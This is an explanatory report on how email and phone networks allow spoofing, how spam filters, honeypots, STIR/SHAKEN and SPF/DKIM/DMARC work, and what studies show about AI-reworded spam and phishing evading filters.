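# What the fights against spam email and robocalls teach about defending against AI-enabled scams

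## How do scam calls and emails reach people, and how is the damage measured?

Spam is unsolicited email sent in bulk, and a robocall is an automated phone call that plays a recorded or artificial voice. Some of this traffic is lawful. Criminals use the rest to tell a false story to millions of people at very little cost. Phishing uses messages that appear to come from a trusted sender to obtain money, passwords or access. In an impersonation scam, the scammer poses as a person, company or agency the victim trusts.

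Email providers, phone companies and regulators have tried to stop scam calls and emails for more than twenty years, and scammers have kept changing their methods. Scammers can now also use generative AI, software that writes text and synthesises speech on request. What these efforts can teach about AI-enabled scams depends partly on why phone and email networks let people pose as someone else and how fraud is measured.

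### Why the networks took the sender's word

Mail servers exchange messages using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). In *Email (in)security*, Debatty (2020) dates the protocol to the 1970s and its first formal standard to 1982, and calls it simple and insecure. According to Megan Kaczanowski on the programming site freeCodeCamp, early servers accepted any message from anyone and passed it to any other server that could help deliver it.

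An email has two sender fields. One is in the "envelope", the instructions that one server passes to another, and identifies whom the receiving server should notify if delivery fails (Princeton University, 2025). The other is the From line in the message's headers, which the reader sees. The sender fills in both and can put a false address in either, just as someone posting a letter can write any return address on the envelope and print any letterhead on the page inside. Falsifying the sender address of an email, or the number shown for a call or text, is called spoofing.

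A writer in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, complained of having no way to prove that a message supposedly from their bank had anything to do with the bank. Nobody could simply rewrite the email protocol, because hundreds of millions of mail programs and servers relied on it. Some servers had still not adopted a major 1993 extension more than a decade later. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the standard, says it has become much more sensitive to the need to resist spam and other attacks since the 2008 version.

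Carriers still set up traditional calls with Signaling System No. 7 (SS7), a design from the 1970s, while internet calls commonly use the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP). Neither has built-in authentication of the calling number, because the designers assumed that only trusted carriers would connect calls (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026, *Robocalls*).

For a long time, phone carriers could reasonably assume that the caller's number was accurate. *Secure Telephone Identity Problem Statement and Requirements* (Peterson, Schulzrinne and Tschofenig, 2014) describes a network with a limited number of carriers that trusted one another to report it correctly. Regulators could easily identify each carrier and punish any that misbehaved. Under those conditions, a cryptographic check would have added cost and provided little protection.

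Voice over IP (VoIP), which carries calls over the internet, removed those conditions. A company could now offer phone service without being a traditional carrier, possibly from outside the country whose numbers it used, and it became harder to tell customers from carriers. The North American network has over 1,000 phone companies, according to *Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points* (Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves, 2024). Most calls cross several of them, and each company passes on little more than the number the caller claims to be calling from. Each company's records show only the previous company in the chain, so finding where a bad call entered the network means asking each company in turn, a process the industry calls traceback.

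Prices also fell. Altwlkany and colleagues note that calls are cheap and unanswered ones cost nothing, and an extra email costs the sender almost nothing, so a scam can fail almost every time and still make money. Suppose one call in 100,000 succeeds. A million calls then yield ten victims, and if each loses $1,835, the median loss Americans reported for phone fraud in 2025, the caller takes in about $18,000.

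Spoofing serves two purposes, which Peterson and colleagues call impersonation and anonymisation. An impersonator shows a particular number, such as a bank's, to be believed. A caller who only wants anonymity can use any number and switches rapidly among many, which makes the calls harder to block and slower to trace. Authentication, a technical check that a call or message comes from the number or domain it claims, works better against impersonation than against anonymisation. Peterson and colleagues warned that robocallers could go on switching identities if numbers stayed cheap and the organisations issuing them did not verify who was requesting them.

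Banning all spoofing would not have solved the problem either, because people who spoof to defraud are already breaking other laws. A ban would also have outlawed useful spoofing. A doctor calling a patient from a personal mobile may want the office number to appear, and a call centre normally shows the number of the company it works for.

### Reaching people, being believed, being paid

In *Consumer Protection*, testimony to Congress for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal audit agency, Bagdoyan (2026) described how scams generally proceed. The scammer contacts the victim, engages them with a false story and then requests a payment. The attempt ends if the scammer can't reach the victim, isn't believed or doesn't get paid. Gift cards, wire transfers and payment apps are among the most common ways to collect. Money sent through a payment app is hard to recover, and a scammer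 needs only the number and PIN of a gift card to spend it.

Filtering is the main defence against scams reaching people. Email providers divert suspected spam, and phone companies block suspicious calls or label them "spam likely". Filters rely on a message's content, its source or the sender's behaviour, so they can catch a scam even when the sender's address is genuine. They also miss some scams and flag some legitimate messages.

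Authentication makes it harder for scammers to pose as someone else. For email, three standards called SPF, DKIM and DMARC together check whether the domain in the From line authorised the message. For calls, North American phone companies use STIR/SHAKEN, in which the caller's phone company digitally signs the number and grades how well it knows the caller. These checks don't test whether the sender or caller is honest. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) explains that STIR/SHAKEN uses only a call's routing data, so it cannot reveal the call's purpose or whether an AI will speak. A scammer calling from a properly rented number can pass the check, which is one reason US rules also require phone companies to vet their customers.

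Payment controls come last. A bank that delays a suspicious transfer can stop a scam that has already got past the filter and convinced the victim. Enforcement affects all three steps, because fines, prosecutions and orders to disconnect a phone company target the people and firms behind the traffic. But it is largely limited to domestic offenders. The Congressional Research Service reports that about 90% of all US robocalls appear to originate within the country, but that a large share of the illegal ones, possibly most, come from overseas.

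Generative AI mainly makes it easier to reach people and to be believed. Altwlkany and colleagues observe that coding assistants help people who can't program use cloud services that place calls in bulk. Speech software now produces voices that sound human, and translation tools let scammers generate audio in languages they do not understand. Voice cloning, which synthesises speech resembling a particular person from a recording, can imitate a relative. Prasad and colleagues expect generative AI to speed up the spread of robocalls that respond to what the recipient says. Generative AI probably helps scammers least with getting paid, since the money still has to pass through a bank, an app or a gift card that they do not control.

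### Not every robocall is a scam

Whether a robocall is legal in the US depends mainly on consent. Automated calls to mobile phones are generally illegal unless the recipient has agreed to them beforehand, and advertising calls require written consent. Rules for home landlines are looser and allow recorded messages without consent if they advertise nothing. Typical lawful robocalls include school closure announcements and pharmacy notices that a prescription is ready. A recorded sales call for a real product is illegal if made without consent, even though it isn't fraud.

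Robocall totals cover all automated calls, but people often quote them as if they counted only scams. In *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.1 Billion Robocalls in May* (2026), the call-blocking company YouMail classed 1.92 billion of that month's calls, or 47%, as telemarketing or scams. The rest were notifications and payment reminders. AARP, the organisation for older Americans, cited the July 2026 total of 4.3 billion in a passage about calls from criminals, but ConsumerAffairs, reporting YouMail's data for that month, put telemarketing and suspected scams at 2.13 billion, just under half.

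Researchers can also mislabel these figures. Altwlkany and colleagues report a monthly average of 2.56 billion robocalls for 2025 and 4.1 billion robocalls for December alone, but the smaller figure very likely counts only telemarketing and scam calls. It is about 62% of the larger one, close to the 60% share that YouMail assigned to those categories as late as April 2026.

Even the subset includes lawful sales calls, so it is not a count of crimes. One health insurance campaign made well over 30 million calls in May 2026 from more than 3,000 numbers. Many recipients reported it as spam, but YouMail thought the campaign might be legal because it used one consistent callback number and the recipients may have given their details to insurance comparison websites.

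YouMail's estimate of telemarketing and scam calls also changes when the company changes how it classifies calls. Scammers have long spread their calls over tens of thousands of numbers to avoid spam labels, a tactic called snowshoeing. Legitimate callers now do it too, so in May 2026 YouMail began to give the tactic less weight. Its estimate dropped 24% in a month when all robocalls fell by about 2%, so most of the drop was presumably due to relabelling.

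### Four ways of counting

YouMail publishes the best-known industry estimate of robocalls. Its executive Michael Rudolph told the Senate that the company launched its Robocall Index in 2015, after years of sorting unwanted messages for users of its voicemail service. The index extrapolates from calls to YouMail's millions of users to the whole country, which gives a prompt monthly figure on a scale no university could match. But people who install a call-blocking app may not receive the same calls as everyone else, and the company sells protection against the problem it measures. Prasad and colleagues add that industry methods are proprietary, and that outsiders can hardly check whether a given call was labelled correctly. Such estimates also count attempts, so an unanswered call counts the same as one that empties a savings account.

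Complaints show what bothers real people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, received 13.7 million reports of unwanted calls between February 2020 and May 2024. Each report gives the date and the number displayed, which may be spoofed. Most victims never file an official complaint. Bagdoyan cites one study in which about 5% of people who had experienced mass-market fraud complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, and a 2015 Justice Department estimate that 15% of fraud victims report to the police. Multiplying the complaints by twenty would not correct for this underreporting, because reporting rates differ between groups. Older adults, for example, tend to lose more and are less likely to report it.

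Honeypots are phone lines or mailboxes that belong to no real user and are set up to record unsolicited calls and emails. Researchers at North Carolina State University run one called the Robocall Observatory, which answers calls with a recorded "Hello". Between April 2019 and May 2024 it received just over 10 million calls. Honeypots don't rely on victims to report calls, and they can capture the audio, so researchers can group calls by their recorded message even when the displayed number keeps changing.

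Honeypots that stay silent miss calls that wait for a person to respond. In one recorded example, the caller asked for the business owner and hung up after six seconds of silence. Prasad and colleagues compared the Observatory with RRAPTOR, a commercial honeypot that plays a series of prompts to keep the caller talking. In the first months of 2024, RRAPTOR collected 2,325 callback numbers (numbers that a recording asks people to call), while the Observatory collected 247. Some of that gap exists because RRAPTOR received nearly three times as many calls and answered all of them. The two also received largely different traffic, as only about 3% of the numbers that called RRAPTOR also called the Observatory.

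Recording calls can change how many robocalls a honeypot receives. Altwlkany and colleagues, who work at the communications company Infobip, ran more than 100,000 lines in many countries and found that far fewer robocalls came in during periods when the lines answered and played a warning about recording. Honeypots are also poor at measuring targeted fraud, because a scammer working from stolen personal data has no reason to call a number that belongs to nobody.

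Reported losses come closest to measuring harm, but they cover only the victims who report, and agencies count them differently. The Government Accountability Office found no common federal definition of a scam and no government-wide estimate of the number of scams or the money lost. The FBI's internet crime centre has no set field for marking a complaint as a scam, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau does not require people to state what they lost. The Federal Trade Commission publishes reported losses by contact method, and phone calls accounted for $1.1 billion in 2025.

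These measures can move in opposite directions without any of them being wrong. Prasad and colleagues found that calls to the Observatory declined over five years while complaints to the FTC showed almost no trend, and that reported losses rose from 2022 to 2023. A rough identity shows how this can happen:

reported losses = calls × share of calls that end in a payment × average payment × share of victims who report

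If calls fall by a quarter but the share that succeed rises by half, reported losses rise by 12.5%, all else equal (0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125). More careful targeting could make reported losses rise while calls fall, and so could a growing willingness to report. The loss figure that Prasad and colleagues cite also covers all fraud nationwide, so losses from texts or social media can raise it while phone calls decline.

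Complaints also tend to lag behind honeypot records. Gupta, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) observed in *Phoneypot* that people often complain only after several calls over a period of time. Prasad and colleagues confirmed the lag by matching numbers across their sources, and found that in most cases the honeypots had logged a number before any consumer reported it. The delay matters because scammers discard numbers quickly. More than half of the 6,010 callback numbers that the Observatory collected were in use for less than a day, so a complaint about one of them would often arrive after the scammer had stopped using it.

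## How well did filters for email and phone calls keep up?

Email had disposable senders long before the phone network did. At first, people who received spam complained to the spammer's internet provider, which could close the account. In *Stopping Spam* (2003), the programmer Paul Graham thought this did some good because every closure raised the spammer's costs. But spammers expected to lose accounts and kept fresh ones ready.

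A blocklist is a shared list of the network addresses of machines that have sent spam. A mail server can check it before accepting a message, which is fast and takes very little computing power. However, an address goes on the list only after somebody receives spam from it, and by then the spammer may have moved to another machine. Meanwhile, innocent people who share the listed address can lose their mail.

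### Counting words

Spammers can change their address, but they still have to deliver a sales pitch, so other filters checked the text. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) described spending about six months writing rules by hand. A rule that checked only for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his legitimate mail (the false alarm rate). The last few percent of spam were much harder to catch, and stricter rules raised the false alarm rate.

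He then had the computer count words instead. He wasn't the first to try this: Graham (2003), in *Better Bayesian Filtering*, credited two papers presented at a conference in 1998. His version started with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. For each word, the program compared how often it occurred in the two piles and calculated the probability that a message containing it was spam. When a new message arrived, the program took the fifteen words whose probabilities (p₁ to p₁₅) lay furthest from 50% and combined them:

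probability of spam = (p₁ × … × p₁₅) / [(p₁ × … × p₁₅) + (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − p₁₅)]

Email with a spam probability above 90% went to the spam folder. The formula assumes that each word is independent evidence, which is only roughly true, since words like "money" and "back" often occur together. But counting words turned up clues that nobody would have written a rule for, such as the code for bright red text, which was as strong a sign of spam as any pornographic word.

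Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, so the odds that a message is spam start at 1 to 1. If the message contains a word that occurs in 8% of spam and 4% of legitimate mail, the odds double. If it also contains a word that occurs in 5% of spam and 0.5% of legitimate mail, they rise tenfold to 20 to 1, a 95% probability of spam. If the spammer replaces the second word with one equally common in both kinds of mail, the odds drop to 2 to 1, or 67%, and the message gets through.

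Graham's own filter was more cautious than this. It counted each word's occurrences in legitimate mail twice, because he thought that for most users losing a real message was about ten times worse than receiving a spam. With that adjustment, the first word in the example doesn't change the odds (8% against a doubled 4%), and the second raises them only to 5 to 1. Even the original message would score 83% and reach the inbox. Most real spam contained far more evidence. One typical message had more than fifteen words that each scored 99%.

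Graham's filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spams in his own mail and flagged nothing legitimate, but it had learned one programmer's vocabulary. No spam he had received mentioned Lisp, a programming language, so the word worked almost like a password. He wanted every user to have a separately trained filter, so that spammers could not tune one message to fool them all. *Spam Filtering's Last Stand*, an essay written in response, argued that personalisation is much weaker than its supporters assumed.

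Graham also hoped that good filters would put spammers out of business. He estimated that at most 15 people in a million responded to a spam, so a filter that cut the response rate much further might make spam not worth sending. That hasn't happened. Sending remained so cheap that spammers could probably make up for a lower response rate by sending more.

### When the spammer knows the filter

One spam email got past Graham's filter because it happened to contain words from his ordinary mail, such as the names of programming languages. Other spammers deliberately padded their messages with innocent text. *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails* (Josten and Weis, 2024) cites earlier work by Webb and colleagues on such camouflaged messages. Filters trained only on plain spam and plain legitimate mail struggled with them, and a simple word-probability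 filter did particularly badly.

In the mid-2000s, many spammers put their message in an image, which left word filters with very little text to analyze. Filter makers responded by adding software that extracts text from images and by giving more weight to other evidence, such as the headers and the sending machine. Graham had guessed in 2002 that spammers would find headers harder to disguise than the message.

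He had also asked, more generally, how well spammers could get past a filter if they knew exactly how it worked. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and colleagues formally modelled this problem as a game in which the filter chooses which messages to flag and the spammer chooses how to alter each one. Every alteration has some drawback for the spammer, such as extra effort or a weaker pitch. The spammer therefore makes the change with the smallest drawback that gets the message through, provided that the gain is worth it. A filter designed with this in mind calculates which innocent-looking messages could be altered spam and raises their spam scores.

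To see the effect in the earlier example, suppose there are 10,000 spam messages and 10,000 legitimate ones. If words occur independently, the two suspicious words appear together in 40 of the spam messages (8% × 5%) and 2 of the legitimate ones (4% × 0.5%), the same 20 to 1 ratio as before. Suppose the neutral word occurs in 1% of both kinds of mail. It then appears with the first suspicious word in 8 spam messages and 4 legitimate ones, or 2 to 1. If the senders of all 40 suspicious messages replace the second suspicious word with the neutral one, that combination appears in 48 spam messages and 4 legitimate ones. A filter designed to account for the switch calculates 12 to 1 odds that a message with this combination is spam, a 92% probability, and flags it.

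The updated filter raises more false alarms. It has to keep flagging the old pair of words, or spammers would go back to it, so it now flags 6 legitimate messages in 10,000 instead of 2. Each disguise that a filter is trained to recognise can add more. The formal model assumes that each side knows a good deal about the other, but real filter operators and spammers have to find this out by trial and error.

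Regularly retraining a filter is the practical alternative to predicting the spammer's next move. Graham noticed that when spammers disguised an incriminating word by misspelling it, the misspelling became even stronger evidence of spam than the original, because nobody wrote it that way in ordinary mail.

### Learning from everyone's mail

Graham's plan gave each user a "delete-as-spam" button to train their own filter. The big mail providers pooled the reports instead, so that one person's report could protect everyone who was about to receive the same message. They also score senders on the past behaviour of their domains and machines, which a spammer can't change by rewriting a message. Having no history is also suspicious. The filters consider this history together with the results of sender authentication.

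Gmail, the largest of these systems, has more than 2.5 billion users. *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024), written by a senior director at Gmail, reports that the service blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. That year Google added a language model trained on such messages, and another model that evaluates hundreds of signals whenever the system flags a risky message.

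The 99.9% figure is a share of messages, and most junk is easy to recognise. A provider that receives a million unwanted messages and lets 1,000 through has blocked 99.9% of them. If spammers then send another million clumsy copies and the filter catches them all, the rate rises to 99.95%, although the same 1,000 messages still reach people. The rate also gives a crude advertisement the same weight as a carefully researched request for a wire transfer, and it leaves out false alarms. Google can only count the misses it learns about, so a scam that nobody recognises or reports may never be included.

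Wen also said the new language model blocked 20% more spam than before. That can't mean 20% more of all spam if Gmail was already stopping over 99.9% of it, so the comparison is presumably with what that part of the system caught previously. According to Wen, users also reported 35% fewer scams in their inboxes during the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier, even though email traffic had surged. This figure is more useful because it measures what got through, although it only includes scams that people noticed.

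Pooled reports also take time to arrive. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) describes an automated campaign of business email compromise, a fraud in which the scammer typically poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money. The campaign reached more than 67,000 users in 42,000 organisations in under three hours. That is an average of about 1.6 users per organisation, so hardly any company would have seen enough copies to spot a pattern on its own. Only a provider that handles mail for many companies could have connected the messages, and it had less than three hours to do so.

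### Phone filters decide before anyone speaks

A phone company has even less time than an email filter to spot a scam, and much less evidence. An email filter can read the whole message before delivering it. A call has no content until someone answers, so a filter that acts before the phone rings can use only metadata, such as the displayed number, the route and the calling pattern. Some newer tools analyze the conversation, but only after the scammer has reached the victim.

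The number displayed for an incoming call is weak evidence of whether the call is unwanted. Prasad and colleagues tested how many calls to their two honeypots a blocklist could have stopped if it contained every number reported to the Federal Trade Commission's Do Not Call complaint system. It would have stopped at most 21.1% of calls at the Robocall Observatory and at most 12.1% at RRAPTOR. These are upper limits because the test assumed that each complaint arrived before the call, and complaints usually came later.

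Blocklists built from one honeypot's callers didn't work well on the other either. Numbers recorded by RRAPTOR would have stopped 16.3% of the Observatory's calls, and the Observatory's list only 9.8% of RRAPTOR's. A list of a phone line's own past callers works best, but it always lets through the first call from each number. RRAPTOR's 948,775 calls came from 544,129 different numbers, so such a list could have stopped at most 42.6% of the calls. The same calculation for the Observatory, over the years that overlap with the complaint data, gives 55.3%. Prasad and colleagues report these two percentages with the honeypots swapped, but their counts of calls and numbers fit the order given here.

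This helps explain an earlier, more optimistic result. In 2018 Pandit and colleagues estimated that blocklists could cut unwanted calls by up to 55%, but they tested their list on the same phone lines that had supplied the numbers. An ordinary subscriber depends on other people's reports and would probably see a reduction closer to the lower figures.

Few numbers called both honeypots, but the recordings overlapped much more. When the researchers compared transcripts, 33.2% of the RRAPTOR calls that they could group by recording belonged to campaigns that the Observatory had also captured. A filter that matched recordings would recognise far more calls than one that matched only numbers, but it would have to answer each call to get the recording.

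Because phone companies have only weak evidence that a call is a scam, they often label it "Scam Likely" and let the person being called decide whether to answer. Blocking is riskier because it can stop a call from a hospital without the patient ever finding out, whereas an email user can check the spam folder.

The label works only if the phone rings, so people don't see it when a caller uses voicemail injection, which puts a recording into their voicemail box without a normal incoming call. From the timing of call signals, the researchers identified 362 campaigns at the Observatory that used this method. These were under 1% of the roughly 43,800 campaigns they found there, so most robocallers evidently didn't need it. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US phone companies, ruled in 2022 that these messages count as robocalls and need the same consent.

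### What machine-written text does to email filters

Language models can reword a spam email cheaply and as often as the sender likes. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) gives the best available measurement of how often spammers use them. Barracuda, an email security company, studied unsolicited and malicious emails sent between February 2022 and April 2025 with researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago. They trained software to recognise AI-written text and tested it on emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. People almost certainly wrote those emails, so any that the software attributed to AI can be treated as false alarms.

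By April 2025, AI had written about 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise messages. The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than those written by people, but they conveyed no more urgency. Some were reworded versions of a single message, which suggested that senders were testing which wording worked best.

Wei Hao, the study's lead author, said the better writing makes spam harder to detect (Wang, 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*). The study could not measure this directly because it used only emails that Barracuda had already identified as spam or attacks. The 51% is therefore a share of what the filters caught. It leaves out any messages that got through, so the true share could be higher or lower.

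Laboratory tests measure how often spam evades filters, but the results can depend heavily on the test setup. Josten and Weis used GPT-3.5 to reword old spam and sent it to SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter that combines many clues into a score. They kept only messages that the filter had caught before rewording. With most of the headers removed, 73.7% of the reworded messages got through. When the headers were left intact except for anonymised addresses and a new date, 9.4% got through. Swapping suspicious words one at a time from a list got at most 0.4% past the filter.

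Real mail arrives with headers, so 9.4% is the more realistic result for this filter. The 73.7% also rests on 137 messages, because SpamAssassin originally caught only 189 of 2,091 without headers. The spam in the test was almost 20 years old, and the filter ran on its default settings. Still, rewording cost about 0.17 cents per message, and the spammer could send each new version to thousands of people.

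*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey since revised with 2026 models, compared ten detectors in a larger benchmark, five from academic research and five in practical use. It scored each detector on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Nine of the ten scored lower on AI-written mail than on human-written mail. SpamAssassin fell from 0.45 to 0.31. The best detector on human-written phishing, an academic system called SecureNet, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. Several detectors already scored low on human-written mail, so they had little room to fall. Rspamd, another open-source filter, went from 0.21 to 0.19.

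The human-written and AI-written messages came from different collections, so some of the drop may reflect other differences between them. Two further comparisons avoid that problem. When the same 1,600 phishing messages were rewritten by three methods, detection varied significantly with the method. Detection also varied when the instructions stayed the same and only the language model changed, and the direction of the change differed between detectors. On phishing written by a DeepSeek model, SecureNet caught 7.4% and another detector caught 87.8%. A good result against one model's writing is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will do against the next model's.

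Graham hoped filters would force spammers to write messages too bland to sell anything, but language models may be able to hide the pitch without weakening it much. In *Next-Generation Phishing* (Afane et al., 2024), the phishing that detectors missed after the freest kind of rewriting contained far fewer open requests to log in or submit information, yet it scored higher on some measures of persuasion, especially appeals to scarcity. The benchmark didn't test whether people fell for the messages.

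Unlike the ten detectors, which read only text, a live email service can also use the sender's history. Opara, Modesti and Golightly (2025), in *Evaluating spam filters and stylometric detection of AI-generated phishing emails*, tested three live services with 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4o. In a summary published by Teesside University, they reported that Yahoo blocked 90% of the emails, while Gmail let 86% through and Outlook 96%.

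The Gmail result can be consistent with Google's 99.9% figure because the two cover different mail. Google's figure covers everything that arrives, most of it from bulk senders with a bad record. A test of 63 messages doesn't generate the volume or user reports that would give a sender such a record. It resembles a small, targeted attack more than a spam run, and the big providers may be far worse at stopping that kind of mail than their overall rate suggests. AI-written text also cannot be the whole explanation, since all three providers received the same kind of emails and Yahoo's result differed from the others.

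Language models can also help detect phishing. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, classified 381 emails with 97.25% accuracy and no false alarms. But even if all 381 emails had been legitimate, the test would have been too small to rule out a true false alarm rate of up to about 0.8%. At that rate, someone who receives 100 legitimate emails a day could lose nearly one a day. Laboratory scores have misled people about phishing filters before. *E-PhishGen* (Pajola, Caripoti and colleagues, 2025) observes that researchers have long reported near-perfect accuracy while phishing continues to reach inboxes.

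AI also weakens the oldest defence, the shared list. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* describes attackers generating so many variations of the same malicious file that security teams collect thousands of identifying details and rarely see any of them twice. Some attacks contain nothing to list, such as the 18% of identified malicious emails in 2025 that were plain conversation inviting the reader to reply or carry out a routine task. A first message asking whether a colleague is at their desk contains no fraud for a filter to find, so the main evidence left is who sent it.

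## What did email authentication change?

SPF, DKIM and DMARC make a sender's address harder to forge by letting the receiving server check its domain, the part after the @ sign. All three rely on the Domain Name System (DNS), the public directory that computers use to look up domains. Only a domain's owner can publish records for it, so a server that finds a record for bank.example can assume that the bank published it.

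### How the checks work

With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a domain's owner publishes a list of the machines that may send the domain's mail. The receiving server takes the sender's domain from the envelope, looks up the list and checks whether the machine delivering the message is on it.

With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), a domain's owner publishes a public key and keeps the matching private key on its mail servers. Those servers add a digital signature to each outgoing message and name the domain they are signing for. The receiving server looks up that domain's public key to verify the signature.

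Neither SPF nor DKIM checks the domain in the From line, so anyone who owns a domain can pass both for that domain while showing the reader a different one. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) closes this gap. A message passes DMARC if it passes SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches, or "aligns" with, the one in the From line. Under the usual "relaxed" setting, the two only have to belong to the same organisation's domain, so a signature from news.bank.example aligns with bank.example. The "strict" setting requires them to be identical.

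The owner also publishes a policy, which is a request about mail that fails:

- **none** expresses no preference, and receivers must not treat the mail differently because of it.
- **quarantine** marks the mail as suspicious, which usually means the spam folder.
- **reject** means that the owner regards a failure as clear evidence of misuse, so the receiver may refuse the message outright.

Domain owners can ask receivers for regular reports on mail sent in their name. A company that starts with a policy of "none" can use the reports to find legitimate senders it had forgotten, such as an outside payroll service, before a stricter policy blocks their mail.

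DMARC had been in wide use for about a decade when the IETF replaced its original informational document with a Proposed Standard in May 2026. According to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026), the changes include a new way to work out which domains belong to the same organisation and a separate policy for subdomains that don't exist. The basic design is the same.

The new text also warns receivers against following "reject" blindly. When a mailing list or an old university address forwards a message, it arrives from a machine that is not on the original sender's SPF list. The DKIM signature usually survives simple forwarding, but a mailing list that edits the message can break it. Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, therefore tell receivers never to reject mail because of the policy alone, and to treat "reject"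 as "quarantine" if they have no other evidence. They doubt that many receivers will comply. Mailing lists have worked around the problem for ten years by rewriting the From line.

### Two messages from "the bank"

Suppose a scammer sends an email from their own machine with bank.example in the From line. If they also put bank.example in the envelope, SPF fails because the machine isn't on the bank's list. If they put their own domain in the envelope, SPF can pass, but for a domain that doesn't match the From line. Similarly, they can add a DKIM signature for their own domain, but they can't sign as bank.example without the bank's private key. Neither check passes for bank.example, so the message fails DMARC. If the bank's policy is "reject", a server that honours it refuses the message. If the policy is "none", the message goes through the ordinary filters and may still reach the inbox.

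Suppose the scammer registers bank-secure.example and sends email from it the same day. They own the domain, so they can publish an SPF list, a public key and even a "reject" policy. SPF and DKIM both pass and match the From line, so the message passes DMARC. The result is correct, because the domain's owner did authorise the message, but the domain has nothing to do with the bank. Herr and Levine explicitly leave lookalike domains out of DMARC's scope, along with display name attacks, in which the scammer puts the bank's name in front of an unrelated address.

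### From voluntary to compulsory

Domain owners were slow to adopt these standards while they were voluntary. Earlier scans cited in *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found SPF records on about 45% to 54% of the million most popular sites. DMARC was much rarer. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) found that 4.6% of the top million domains had a valid DMARC record in 2017 and only 0.6% had a "reject" policy.

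A broader scan five years later had similar results. The *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) reported that 31% of 251 million domains had SPF records and 3% had DMARC records. About half of the DMARC records were set to "none", so only around 1.5% of all domains had a policy requesting action on mail that failed the check. Many of the other domains presumably send no email, but scammers can spoof them too.

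Part of the reason is that the owner does the work and takes the risk, while much of the benefit goes to strangers who would otherwise receive spoofed mail. Herr and Levine note that an owner may need many months of reports to be sure all its legitimate mail passes. An owner who moves to "reject" too early loses its own invoices and password resets.

Mandates increased adoption much faster. In 2017 the US government ordered civilian federal agencies to adopt all three standards and move to "reject". *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that DMARC adoption among these agencies rose from about 14% to over 91% within eighteen months. These figures measure compliance and don't show how much fraud the order prevented.

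No government could give such an order to every sender in the world, but a large mailbox provider can refuse mail from senders who don't comply. In 2022, Gmail began requiring some form of authentication for all email sent to its users. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) announced stricter rules for bulk senders, those sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. From February 2024, they had to set up both SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC record, and align SPF or DKIM with the From line. They also had to offer one-click unsubscribing and keep user spam reports below a set limit. Yahoo introduced similar requirements.

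Google phased in the penalties and scheduled enforcement of the DMARC record for June 2024 at the earliest, but senders reacted quickly. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports that 2.5 million domains added authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024.

Microsoft followed in May 2025 with similar rules for Outlook.com, Hotmail and Live addresses. Microsoft's *Outlook.com New Requirements for High‐Volume Senders* set out a plan to send failing mail to the junk folder from 5 May and reject it later. BetaNews' *Microsoft cracks down on bulk email with strict new Outlook rules* (2025) reported that rejections began on 5 May, although a notice on Microsoft's site for senders still described the junk folder as the first step. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* confirms that the company now rejects such messages.

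Gmail stepped up enforcement in November 2025. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Gmail can temporarily or permanently reject bulk mail that isn't authenticated or doesn't align, or send it to the spam folder. Gmail treats senders without a DMARC record less severely, though it may slow their mail and won't help them with delivery problems.

Both Google and Microsoft accept "none" as a DMARC policy. Valimail, which sells DMARC services, reported that most email marketers chose that policy in their hurry to comply, and that most did not ask for reports. A domain owner who chooses "none" without reports is not asking receivers to block spoofed mail and will not be alerted to it through DMARC. The providers' rules partly make up for this, since Gmail can reject bulk mail that fails alignment whatever policy the owner has chosen.

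### What Google's figures measure

Most of the evidence on what these mandates achieved comes from Google:

| Reported change | Compared with | Published |
|---|---|---|
| 75% fewer unauthenticated messages received by Gmail users | Before the 2022 requirement, with no exact dates | October 2023 |
| 65% fewer unauthenticated messages sent to Gmail users, or 265 billion fewer in 2024 | No stated baseline period | October 2024 |
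| 35% fewer scams reported by users in the first month of the holiday season | The same period in 2023 | December 2024 |

Kumaran reported the 75% figure. Forbes published the 65% and 265 billion figures in an article that Valimail summarised. If the 65% drop started where the 75% drop ended, the two together would have removed about 91% of the original unauthenticated mail (1 − 0.25 × 0.35), but Google hasn't said that it did.

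The volume of unauthenticated mail is a poor measure of fraud. It falls when Gmail rejects a spoofed message, but also when a legitimate newsletter or a spammer adds an authentication signature. Only the rejections keep mail out of the inbox, and some of the rejected messages were probably legitimate mail from badly configured senders.

If the drop of 265 billion unauthenticated messages covers January to early October 2024, it comes to a little under a billion a day. Kumaran wrote in 2023 that Gmail was blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. Even if every one of those unauthenticated messages had been unwanted, the drop would equal about 6% of what the filters were already stopping.

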